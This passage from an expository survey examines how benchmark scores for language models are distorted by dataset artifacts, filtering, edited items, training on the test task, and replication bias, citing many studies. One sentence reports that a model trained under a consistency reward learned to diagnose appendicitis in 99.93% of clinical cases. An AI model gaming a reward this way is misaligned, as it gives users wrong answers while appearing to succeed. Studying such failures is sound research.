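Filtering also distorts the scores on the questions that remain. With the images restored, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter had kept only questions that GPT-5.1 had answered incorrectly without the images, so the model lost the point whenever it repeated its earlier answer. Li found the same selection bias in benchmarks filtered by the models they rank. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on the other two benchmarks after filtering, but the new gaps of 1.1 and 2.0 points, on about 430 and 510 questions, are too small to establish which model is better. Asadi and colleagues advise against treating the filtered scores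 as absolute.

Filtering can also create new artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting contradictions that contain "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it would become a clue to those labels.

Nor does a failed baseline prove that a test is clean. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a version of SNLI with one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. Each pair of words identified the label:

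| | Hypothesis word B | Hypothesis word D | Hypothesis word F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise word A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise word C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| Premise word E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every code word appears once with every label, so neither word predicts the label alone, but a model that sees both can get every item right without understanding either sentence. Real data contain milder cases, such as SNLI, where a hypothesis-only classifier got 70.1% and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. With that noun, the classifier solved 15% of the items that had seemed safe because it couldn't solve them from the hypothesis alone.

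### Testing whether models use the clues

Partial-input baselines show that a shortcut exists, but not that a model uses it when given the whole item. Similarly, a student who could guess an answer from the options might still read the question. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, edited items to test whether models use the shortcut when they have the full input.

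Srikanth and Rudinger's method resembles building a contrast set, in which experts make small changes to test items that usually alter the correct answer. Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, built such sets for ten datasets and found that scores fell by up to 25%. Srikanth and Rudinger chose items that simple models had answered correctly, mostly without the context, then rewrote the context so that the correct label changed. In one item, a girl walking an ox through a green field became a girl riding an ox across the Sahara, so the hypothesis that she was riding in a desert went from false to true.

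A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would keep its old answer and fail. RoBERTa, a language model trained on the full SNLI items, got 73% of the edited SNLI items right on average, so it was using the premise. But it had scored 91% on the ordinary test, and it got only 42% right when the edit changed the correct answer from neutral to entailment. Artifacts may explain part of this drop, but the edited items may also have been harder.

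A simpler test is to delete the premise and give only the hypothesis to a model trained on both sentences. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) did this on MultiNLI. The accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa fell to about 35%, no better than always guessing the most common label, which seemed to show that they weren't using the shortcut. But Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that an item without a premise is unlike anything in the training data, so a model may fail on it for that reason alone.

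They instead replaced the premise with one from another item. Two unrelated sentences are almost always neutral, so a model that uses the premise should switch to neutral if it had given another answer. On MultiNLI, versions of BERT and RoBERTa kept their original answer after 25% to 36% of the swaps. The deletion results for the same model families had therefore been falsely reassuring. On three reading-comprehension datasets, part of the input alone predicted the answer even better than on MultiNLI, yet models changed their answer after more than 95% of the swaps. The strength of an artifact is therefore a poor guide to how much models use it.

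A model that only checked for shared words would pass the swapping test, because random pairs of sentences share few words. The method also failed on SNLI, where so many captions describe similar scenes that "neutral" was correct for only 70% of a sample of swapped pairs.

### Separating wording from arithmetic

These edits show whether a model responds to a part of the item. In *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022) also separated the reasons for that response. They studied word problems such as one in which Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more. Each problem consists of numbers N and a text template T. The template contains an operation O (here, addition) and surface wording S (Mark, trees, planting). The operation and the numbers determine the correct answer G.

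A model that reasons well should change its result R only when the correct result G changes, so in the causal graph the numbers N should affect R only through G. A direct arrow from N to R would mean that the model reacts to particular numbers, perhaps because they were common in its training data. A direct arrow from the story S to R would mean that the model reacts to the story.

The total effect of the numbers is the average change in the model's output when they are replaced:

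TCE(N on R) = E[δ(P, P′)], where P′ = P(R | T, do(N = n′))

P and P′ are the model's probabilities for each possible result before and after the change. In the simplest version, δ is 1 if the most probable result changes and 0 if it doesn't. The direct effect, DCE(N → R), uses the same formula, but only with new numbers that leave the answer unchanged. For example, Mark might have 10 trees and plant 15, which also makes 25. The direct effect of the wording is measured by switching to another story with the same operation and numbers.

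A robust model needs both small direct effects and a large total effect, since a model that answered 25 to every problem would also have direct effects of zero. Turning an addition problem into a subtraction problem requires changing some words, so Stolfo and colleagues could not isolate the effect of the operation. Instead, they compared the total effect of changing the template with the direct effect of the wording. The difference only roughly indicates the operation's influence, because the total effect may not equal the sum of the wording's direct effect and the operation's effect.

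They applied the framework to thirteen GPT models of that period. Among models without instruction tuning (training to follow instructions), larger ones tended to respond more to changes in the correct answer but were not necessarily less affected by irrelevant changes. The largest GPT-3 models, which had instruction tuning, were much better on both measures. An accuracy score alone would not have distinguished greater responsiveness to the correct answer from greater robustness to irrelevant changes.

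### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates and filled each one with 50 different sets of names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Another test added a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five kiwis, and scores fell by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

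Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) replied in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* that some of the variation was noise. If a model solves 80% of such problems, its score on a set of 100 has a standard error of up to 4 points, and scores on 50 such sets could easily range over 16 points by chance. They added that the templates seemed to produce larger numbers than the original problems. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, so a model could reason the same way on both versions and still score lower on the new one.

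The kiwi result is harder to attribute to chance, but it has more than one explanation. In a school word problem, nearly every number matters, and a reader may assume that the writer mentioned the small kiwis for a reason. Giving people the same problems under the same conditions would help show how much of the drop comes from the misleading clause. The models date from 2024, so the sizes of the drops are weak evidence about current models, but such drops are still hard to interpret.

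### When an edit changes more than intended

The same problem affects most experiments that alter items. An edit meant to remove a clue can also make the item harder, longer or less familiar. It may also lower a score only because the model had memorised the original. Stolfo and colleagues' measure of the direct effect of the numbers can also be affected, because 12 + 13 and 9 + 16 have the same answer but only the second requires carrying.

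In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to make small edits to medical questions about images. In 306 questions, the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, and the edits removed this difference. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points on average across 17 model configurations. Removing words such as "always" and "never" that made wrong options look implausible lowered it by 3.5 points, and removing giveaway phrases about location or direction lowered it by 4.8.

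To check whether the questions had simply become harder, Wang and colleagues compared which wrong options models chose before and after the edits for length. Models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched ones 2.9 points less often, whereas general confusion would have raised both. This is good evidence that the edited options caused the drop in accuracy, but it does not show why. Making a wrong option longer and more specific may remove the old clue and also make the option more plausible, which would make the question legitimately harder. Wang and colleagues accept that greater plausibility may have contributed.

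A control edit can help. Suppose a model falls from 80% to 71% when an edit removes a clue, and from 80% to 76% after an edit of similar length and style that leaves the clue in place. The estimated effect of the clue is then

(80 − 71) − (80 − 76) = 5 points

This is correct if the two edits change difficulty and familiarity by the same amount. Experimenters can make this assumption more plausible by asking experts to rate both versions, or by reversing the edit to see whether the score recovers.

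Edits can also distort comparisons between models. Psychologists who study children use the term "task demands" for difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the ability being tested, such as understanding an oddly phrased question. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested the same abilities in easier and harder ways on 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For reasoning tasks, they either asked the model to write the answer or compared the probabilities it gave to a fixed set of answers. For grammar, they either asked the model which of two sentences was better or checked which one it found more probable.

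The more demanding methods generally gave lower scores, and the gap was larger for smaller models. This effect of model size on the gap was statistically significant for analogies, word prediction and grammar, but not for trick problems with a tempting wrong answer. The gap was also larger early in the training of one 7-billion-parameter model. An edit that makes a question more awkward could therefore hurt a small model more than a large one, even if both have the ability being tested.

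Chandak and colleagues interpret a similar gap in the opposite way. They gave Qwen2.5-7B hard mathematics problems from MATH, with and without answer options. Multiple-choice marks agreed poorly with marks for written answers (0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement), mainly because the model picked the right option for problems it could not solve on its own. Hu and Frank would call writing the answer an extra demand that can hide a model's ability, whereas Chandak and colleagues think the options can let a model score well without that ability. The better description depends on the capability being tested. A forced choice is a reasonable way to test whether a model distinguishes good grammar from bad, but a user who needs solutions to mathematics problems will not have a list of options to choose from.

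### What it means to ignore a feature

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a formal definition of a model that takes no notice of an irrelevant feature. Suppose a model f predicts a customer's rating from the text X of a review, and Z is whether the customer typed it on a phone or a computer. X(z) is the text that the customer would have written with device z. The model is counterfactually invariant to Z if, for any two values z and z′,

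f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

A model is invariant to the writer's device if switching the device would never change its prediction. Experimenters can test this directly by editing the text when they know how to produce the other version, but nobody knows exactly what a phone user would have typed on a computer. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived patterns that an invariant model must show in unedited data. The pattern to look for depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

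A customer decides on a rating and then writes the review, so here the label Y causes the text. An invariant model can use only those aspects of the text that the device does not affect. Among reviews with the same rating, its predictions must therefore be independent of the device:

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

In other cases the text causes the label, as when readers judge whether a review is helpful. If Z and Y are correlated only because they have a common cause, an invariant model's predictions must be independent of Z across the whole dataset:

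f(X) ⊥ Z

Comparing only items with the same label would be a mistake here. The label depends both on the text and on the common cause it shares with Z, so holding it fixed can create a correlation between text and device that was not there before. (If the correlation between Z and Y arose from the selection of items instead, the first test applies again, under further assumptions.)

An invented example shows the effect of using the wrong test. Customers typed 40% of 500 complaints and 10% of 500 favourable reviews on phones. An invariant model correctly classifies 90% of the complaints and 90% of the favourable reviews, whether or not they were typed on a phone.

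| | Phone | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints that the model calls complaints | 180 of 200 (90%) | 270 of 300 (90%) |
| Favourable reviews that it calls complaints | 5 of 50 (10%) | 45 of 450 (10%) |
| All reviews that it calls complaints | 185 of 250 (74%) | 315 of 750 (42%) |

The rows for each label show no effect of the device. Comparing reviews with the same label is the right test because the label caused the text. The 32-point gap in the bottom row comes entirely from the larger share of complaints among phone users' reviews, so it is not evidence that the model is biased against them.

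The same distinction applies to the language-inference datasets. SNLI's workers had a label before they wrote a hypothesis, so the label caused the wording. In datasets where people judged existing pairs of sentences, the text caused the label. In either case, passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be independent of the feature, because the feature's effects on individual items can cancel out on average.

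### Which correlations count as artifacts

Researchers who apply these tests have to decide which features should be irrelevant. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a general rule to replace case-by-case decisions. They argued that in tasks that require real language understanding, no single word should carry information about the label, because the rest of the text can always reverse its meaning. For example, "amazing" is usually praise, but putting "not" before it reverses that. Under this rule, every correlation between a single word and the label in such a task counts as an artifact.

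This gives a simple statistical check. If a word appears in n items, a proportion p̂ of which have a certain label, and the label's expected proportion is p₀, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

measures how far the word departs from the rule. With three equally common labels, a word that appears in 300 hypotheses, 40% of them contradictions, has a z of about 2.4. The same proportion among 30,000 hypotheses gives a z of about 24. A large z is therefore strong evidence that a correlation exists, but the correlation may still be too weak to affect scores much.

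Eisenstein (2022) objected to this rule in his paper *Informativeness and Invariance*. Using a toy grammar that generates sentences and labels, he showed that a word can correlate with a label even if changing the word would never change the label. A word can also be uncorrelated with the label even though changing it would change the label. The second case matters for benchmarks because words that each pass the single-word check perfectly can together reveal every answer, as Feng and colleagues' code words do.

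Eisenstein also argues that almost every word in natural text will have some correlation with the label, so the rule flags far too much. "Amazing" is real evidence that a review is positive, and a model that ignored the word would be worse at understanding reviews. He concludes that people need knowledge of the subject to tell harmful correlations from useful ones.

The medical questions illustrate how specific that knowledge may have to be. Wang and colleagues note that a chest tube visible in an X-ray can be the subject of one question. In another, the tube may reveal that the patient has already been treated, which gives away a diagnosis the model was supposed to make from the lungs. No statistic computed over the whole dataset can distinguish the two questions, and removing every tube would ruin the first question in order to fix the second.

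## Experiments that give every model the same preparation

Editing benchmark questions may make them harder, so researchers can instead train every model for the kind of task in the benchmark before testing it. If one model led only because its developers had prepared it better for such questions, its lead should shrink.

Training on the test task means using knowledge of the kind of task tested to shape training, without using the test items themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, introduced the term for practices they consider acceptable, or at least unavoidable. For example, the developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 included instruction data in pretraining. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their text to look more like questions and answers, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mix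 partly by its effect on benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which uses a classifier to find pretraining documents that resemble benchmark examples and, by default, keeps the top 10% of the text.

### Older and newer models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention such practices at about that time. They estimated each model's pretraining compute as six times its parameters times its training tokens. By this measure, Llama 3 8B (15 trillion tokens) and Llama 2 70B (2 trillion) used similar amounts. They then fitted

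A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is accuracy, C is compute, r is the score from guessing and ε is noise. In the formula, a model performs at chance until its compute passes a threshold c, and then its accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute. This advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K.

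The researchers then fine-tuned every model before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. After fine-tuning, the gap on each benchmark was about half a point and not statistically significant. The older models gained far more, and some rose more than ten points from chance level.

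Equal scores could also mean that fine-tuning had damaged the newer models. Fine-tuning at the usual learning rate did lower accuracy in Qwen 2 and four other newer models, so the researchers used a smaller rate for those. They also checked MMLU by using the best-scoring of five learning rates for each newer model, while leaving the older models as they were. The gap between newer and older models moved only from −0.5 to 0.5 points.

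Fine-tuning also changed the models' ranking. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that models moved an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K, and one moved 21. On MMLU, the average move was 4.8 places and the largest was 16. As released, the Qwen 1.5 family looked far better than Llama 2, and every Pythia model scored at chance. After fine-tuning, all three families followed much the same trend with compute.

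Fine-tuning also made progress since November 2023 look smaller. The researchers plotted the best accuracy available at each level of compute, with and without the newer models, and found that fine-tuning reduced the area between the two curves sixfold. But comparing models at equal compute leaves out an advantage of the newer ones. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B with about a ninth of the parameters, which makes it much cheaper to run.

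### Recreating the gap

If preparation explains the gap between newer and older models, preparing only some of the models should produce a gap. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each older model on the same task data and compared the copies with the originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the gaps between newer and older models. A further round of fine-tuning, applied to both the copies and the originals, reduced the difference to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

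The experiment shows that the adjustment can remove an advantage that came from task training. But it was an easy case, because the same data both created the advantage and removed it. Real developers use different data, which outsiders usually can't obtain.

The other check changed the format of the test. The standard versions of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag use cloze scoring, in which the tester counts the answer with the highest probability as the model's choice, without showing the model a list of options. Newer models had no significant advantage on either benchmark. When the researchers listed the options with letters, as MMLU does, a gap of roughly MMLU's size appeared on both. The gap disappeared after they fine-tuned every model on the multiple-choice data. When they switched MMLU to cloze scoring, the newer models' advantage was small and not significant.

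This is the best evidence in the study, because the facts tested were the same in both formats. Newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not have noticeably more knowledge. Leaked test items are a less likely explanation, since a model that had memorised ARC's answers should also have assigned them higher probability under cloze scoring. But GSM8K, where the gap was more than twice as large, has no equivalent check.

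### Preparation as a mediator

An appendix to the study sets out the causal assumptions. Recency N affects compute C, the amount of test-task training T, and accuracy A. Compute affects T and A, and T affects A. With linear effects for everything except compute, this gives

T = f(C) + φN + δ

A = g(C) + ψN + γT + η + ε

where f and g are curves, η is a constant, and δ and ε are noise. The coefficient ψ is the direct effect of recency, meaning any effect at equal compute that does not pass through test-task training. The effect that does pass through it is γφ, the effect of recency on T multiplied by the effect of T on accuracy.

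Outsiders can't observe T. The researchers treat fine-tuning as an intervention, do(T = t), that brings every model to the same level t. The term γT is then the same for all models and becomes part of the constant:

A under do(T = t) = g(C) + ψN + constant + ε

A regression on the scores after fine-tuning therefore estimates ψ. To estimate the mediated effect, the researchers subtract each model's score after fine-tuning from its score before. The terms g(C) and ψN cancel, which leaves γ(T − t) and noise. Replacing T with its own equation gives

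difference = γφN + γf(C) + constant + noise

so the coefficient on N in this second regression is the mediated effect. The estimates, in percentage points with standard errors in brackets, are:

| Effect of recency | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (ψ) | −0.4 (0.9) | 0.0 (3.2) |
| Through test-task training (γφ) | 7.1 (1.8) | 16.8 (3.2) |

The estimated direct effect on MMLU is close to zero and fairly precise. For GSM8K, the standard error is large enough that the data are compatible with a direct effect of five or six points in either direction.

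T is a mediator in this graph, so whether its effect distorts the comparison depends on the question. All seven points count if the question is how much better newer models answer MMLU questions as released, but the direct effect is the right measure if the question is whether newer models would still lead had every developer prepared equally. The word "confounds" in the paper's title fits a different question, such as whether a new architecture improves scores. Newer models are more likely both to have the architecture and to have trained on the test task, so the effect of the training could be mistaken for an effect of the architecture.

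Compute is also a mediator, since developers now use more of it. Holding it fixed excludes progress from larger training runs, so a direct effect of zero doesn't mean models had stopped improving.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent if models perform at about chance level up to some scale and then improve sharply. Such jumps matter for forecasting because tests of small models don't reveal them in advance. Performance on both MMLU and GSM8K follows this pattern, and the threshold c in the first formula marks where the jump begins.

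Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tracked the threshold while fine-tuning the older models. On MMLU, it was about 10²² operations before fine-tuning, the compute used for Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 training examples, it fell to about 6 × 10²⁰, the scale of Pythia 410M. On GSM8K, it fell from 2.2 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²¹ after 320,000 examples. A straight line relating MMLU accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in accuracy before fine-tuning and 95% after 64,000 examples.

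Much of the jump in MMLU performance seems to come from larger models learning to handle multiple-choice questions, while knowledge grows more gradually. Cloze scoring gave a smoother trend, even with accuracy as the metric. Schaeffer and others had earlier attributed emergence to all-or-nothing metrics such as accuracy, but MMLU performance still rose sharply at about the same scale under the Brier score, which measures how close a model's probabilities are to the right answer.

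Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues wrote in an early abstract that emergent behaviour largely vanishes after the adjustment. In the published abstract, they wrote that it disappears gradually as models train on the test task, which describes these results better. Anyone who uses the models without fine-tuning will still see the jump. Forecasters can fine-tune small models to detect an ability that would otherwise become visible only at a larger scale, but they need to know which ability to look for and have training data for it.

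### Agreement between rankings

If unequal preparation distorts rankings, equal preparation should make different benchmarks agree. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), using 24 benchmarks and 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training set, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

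The measure of agreement was Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Fine-tuning raised the average from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on 76% of model pairs before fine-tuning and 88% afterwards. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Putting five solved examples in the prompt, a much weaker form of preparation, raised the overall average only to 0.61.

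Much of the agreement depends on having both large and small models in the sample:

| Parameters (billions) | Tau as released | Tau after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Preparation helped in every size group, but a tau of 0.28 means two benchmarks still ranked about 36% of model pairs in opposite orders. A user choosing among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters would therefore learn much less from a single benchmark than the overall average suggests.

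Fine-tuning also increased the share of variation in scores explained by the first principal component, the single dimension that explains the most variation, from 70% to 86%. Zhang and colleagues infer that one latent factor dominates a model's "potential", their term for its performance after adaptation. That factor correlates with pretraining compute, so it may reflect how much training a model had more than it reflects any one ability.

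Fine-tuning could have created the agreement. To test this, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted texts from 2025, written after all the models were released. For base models, rankings on this measure before any fine-tuning agreed well with benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (0.78), which is evidence that the agreement reflects something already in the models. For instruction-tuned models, agreement was only 0.51. The results may make the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers dropped five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models had failed to improve with fine-tuning.

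Rankings can also disagree because of how testers score the answers. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined cybersecurity tests on which a single component explained 95% of the variation in scores. Yet when two benchmarks for rating software vulnerabilities ranked the same ten models, the rankings agreed only weakly (0.29), and agreement was similarly weak for identifying attackers (0.24). The paired tests used incompatible rules for extracting and scoring answers. Fine-tuning might teach a model each test's answer format, but it can't reconcile scoring rules that reward different things.

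### Whether the models end up equally prepared

The causal analysis requires that fine-tuning bring every model to the same level of preparation, and giving each model the same extra training does this only if the benefits eventually level off. Suppose preparation can add at most 20 points on a benchmark, and a newer model already has 19 of them while an older one has none. Enough training brings both to 20. If the benefits never leveled off, the same training would raise both models equally and leave the 19-point gap. On MMLU and GSM8K, the older models caught up and the newer ones gained little, which supports the assumption that the benefits level off.

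The evidence is weaker for five harder benchmarks, where Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reused the fine-tuned models without preparing them specifically for the new tests:

| Benchmark | Newer models' advantage (points) | Size of gap after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 |
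| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The remaining gaps on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5 are statistically significant. The researchers suggest that their training data did not match these tests closely enough. Most of their multiple-choice examples had four options, while MMLU-Pro has ten. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options, fine-tuning reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant and supports their explanation. For MATH Level 5, they point to its heavier use of typeset equations but report no similar experiment, so the newer models may be better at hard mathematics.

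The results for GPQA and MuSR suggest that newly written or restricted tests would not solve the problem. The leaderboard's organisers considered both benchmarks uncontaminated at the time, but newer models had an advantage on them that disappeared after fine-tuning.

A harder objection is that fine-tuning may erase real differences by teaching the ability itself. An older model that has just trained on 600,000 mathematics problems may have become better at mathematics. If it then matches a newer model, this shows that such training can close the gap, but not that the newer model's lead came only from familiarity with the test. The causal analysis can't separate gains in ability from familiarity with the test, because T includes everything the fine-tuning teaches. Fine-tuning does not erase every difference, however, since models with more compute still scored higher afterwards.

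*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) uses a preparation that supplies far less new information. In the first stage, a model practises on one question with a known answer. In the second, it answers each benchmark question many times, and training rewards the answers that match its most common one, without using an answer key. On MATH500, a selection of problems from MATH, models did almost as well on questions held out of the training as on those used in it.

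Before the preparation, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned for reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After every model received the same preparation, the lead almost disappeared. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's answers, kept an advantage, so the method doesn't make all models equal.

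The 27-point figure is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the scores before preparation came from the original papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the later ones with their own setup, so the two sets differ in more than preparation. On MATH500, for example, a reasoning version of Llama 3.2 3B scored 50.0% in the original paper and 46.3% after preparation. Its base model went from 0.6% to 40.5%, which suggests that it had produced hardly any usable answers before. Second, Wu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen models were trained on leaked mathematics problems. If so, practice on those problems could have brought out memorised answers as well as latent skill. The Llama results make memorisation less likely to be the whole explanation.

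The choice of preparation also affects the scores. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. With so few examples, this does not contradict saturation after 600,000 examples, but it does mean that the choice of a shared preparation can favour some models. Wang and Heckel's own method can also fail badly. On a set of clinical cases, a model that skipped the first stage learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers, because consistent answers were enough to earn the reward.

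### Closed models

Preparing a model requires training it, which some companies don't easily allow for their commercial models. Zhang and colleagues accept this limit but blame the companies. Many newer benchmarks also lack training data. Time is a smaller obstacle for small models. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, Wang and Heckel's method took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, compared with about 32 times for supervised fine-tuning. Their method is unsuitable for writing code, where agreement among a model's answers is a poor sign that they are correct.

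*Before They Can Solve* (2026) estimates potential without fine-tuning each model. Its tests of ten base models predicted how their post-trained versions would rank on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, and outsiders seldom have the base version of a closed model. Anyone can put solved examples in the prompt, but doing so improved agreement less than half as much as fine-tuning did.

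The evidence therefore comes from open models, most of them much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also repeated their analysis on 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. The newer models outscored the older ones by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K, and fine-tuning reduced these gaps to 0.1 and 2.7. Companies could run the same comparison on their own models, including successive versions of a closed model.

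### Preparation as capability

Many users would disagree that models should have equal preparation. They will use a model as released, and a model that needs 600,000 examples before it can solve school arithmetic is less useful to them than one that already can. On this view, preparing a model for a task is part of making it capable. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues concede that "an unfair advantage for some may be the feature of others".

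They compare the practice to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban such training, and other athletes adopted it. The comparison also supports the opposing view, because the altitude-trained runners really were better at running in Mexico City. Their results would have been misleading only if used to predict races at sea level.

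The right comparison therefore depends on how people will use the model. A hospital that plans to adapt a base model to its own records should compare candidates after preparation, and so should an evaluator who fears that someone could cheaply fine-tune a model for a dangerous task. A person choosing a chatbot should compare models as released. Zhang and colleagues have moved towards this position. In July 2025, they recommended making equal preparation a default part of benchmarking, while the 2026 version of their paper presents it as a complement to ordinary testing.

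For MMLU, the cloze results support the sceptics' view, because skill with lettered options is of little use outside exams. The case for counting preparation as capability is stronger for GSM8K, since few people would call solving arithmetic problems just a test-taking skill. Researchers could test this by checking whether training the older models on the 600,000 problems also made them better at other mathematical work, such as finding errors in a household budget. If it did, much of the newer models' 19-point lead was probably a real lead in mathematics.

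## Comparisons with newly written tests and across cut-off dates

Outsiders usually can't retrain a closed model, but they can test it on questions that weren't in its training data. They can write a new version of an old test, or compare the model's scores on items published before and after its cut-off date, after which no text was added to its training data. In both cases, a higher score on the older items could mean that their being public raised the model's score, or just that the newer items are harder.

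### The ImageNet replication

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs for training and testing image classifiers. By 2019, researchers had been tuning their models against the same test images for almost a decade, so some of the progress might have applied only to those images. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the original source, and followed the original labelling procedure (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). The models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs.

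They split such a drop into three parts:

A(old) − A(new) = [A(old) − D(old)] + [D(old) − D(new)] + [D(new) − A(new)]

A is a model's accuracy on the actual test images, and D is the accuracy it would have on an unlimited supply of images of the same kind. The first bracket is how much tuning models to particular images inflates their accuracy. The second is the difference in difficulty between the old and new kinds of image, and the third is chance. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one percentage point of the drop, so the rest must come from inflation, difficulty or both.

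When one model scores lower on a new test, its old score may have been inflated or the new test may be harder. To distinguish these explanations, Recht and colleagues compared models from across the decade. If tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. But AlexNet, an early neural network, lost 12.5 points (from 56.5% to 44.0%), while the best model lost 10.7 (from 82.9% to 72.2%), and the ranking hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, a test with smaller images, the best model lost 2.9 points and a method that predates deep networks lost 12.5.

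The smaller losses of the better models don't show that they cope better with new images. Recht and colleagues give a simple model in which a classifier has skill s and the images have difficulties spread normally around an average μ, with standard deviation σ:

accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal curve. A harder test raises μ and lowers the number inside Φ by the same amount for every classifier, but accuracy drops by fewer percentage points when it is near 100%. The number inside Φ fell by 0.45 for both of those CIFAR-10 models. A uniformly harder test would produce an equal fall, so this result is no evidence that the newer model's score was more inflated. As Recht and colleagues acknowledge, this comparison would not detect inflation that affected every model equally.

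Difficulty depended heavily on how the researchers chose the photographs. Crowd workers had looked at candidate photographs and picked out those that showed, for example, a goldfish. The share of workers who picked a photograph is its selection frequency, which averaged 71% for the original test images. Recht and colleagues built three new test sets from the same candidates:

| Photographs chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
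|---|---|---|
| To match the original frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| From those with a frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Those with the highest frequencies | 93% | +2.1 points |

The main results come from the matched set, which should have been about as hard as the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that it was harder, because ten or so workers per photograph give only a rough measure. They compare the problem to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. After ten flips each, a few fair coins may also have landed heads every time, but they will average five heads on the next ten flips. Similarly, a photograph from the unfiltered Flickr candidates that scored 80% had probably scored that high by chance. Chance was less likely to explain the same score for an original ImageNet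 photograph, which had already passed a filter.

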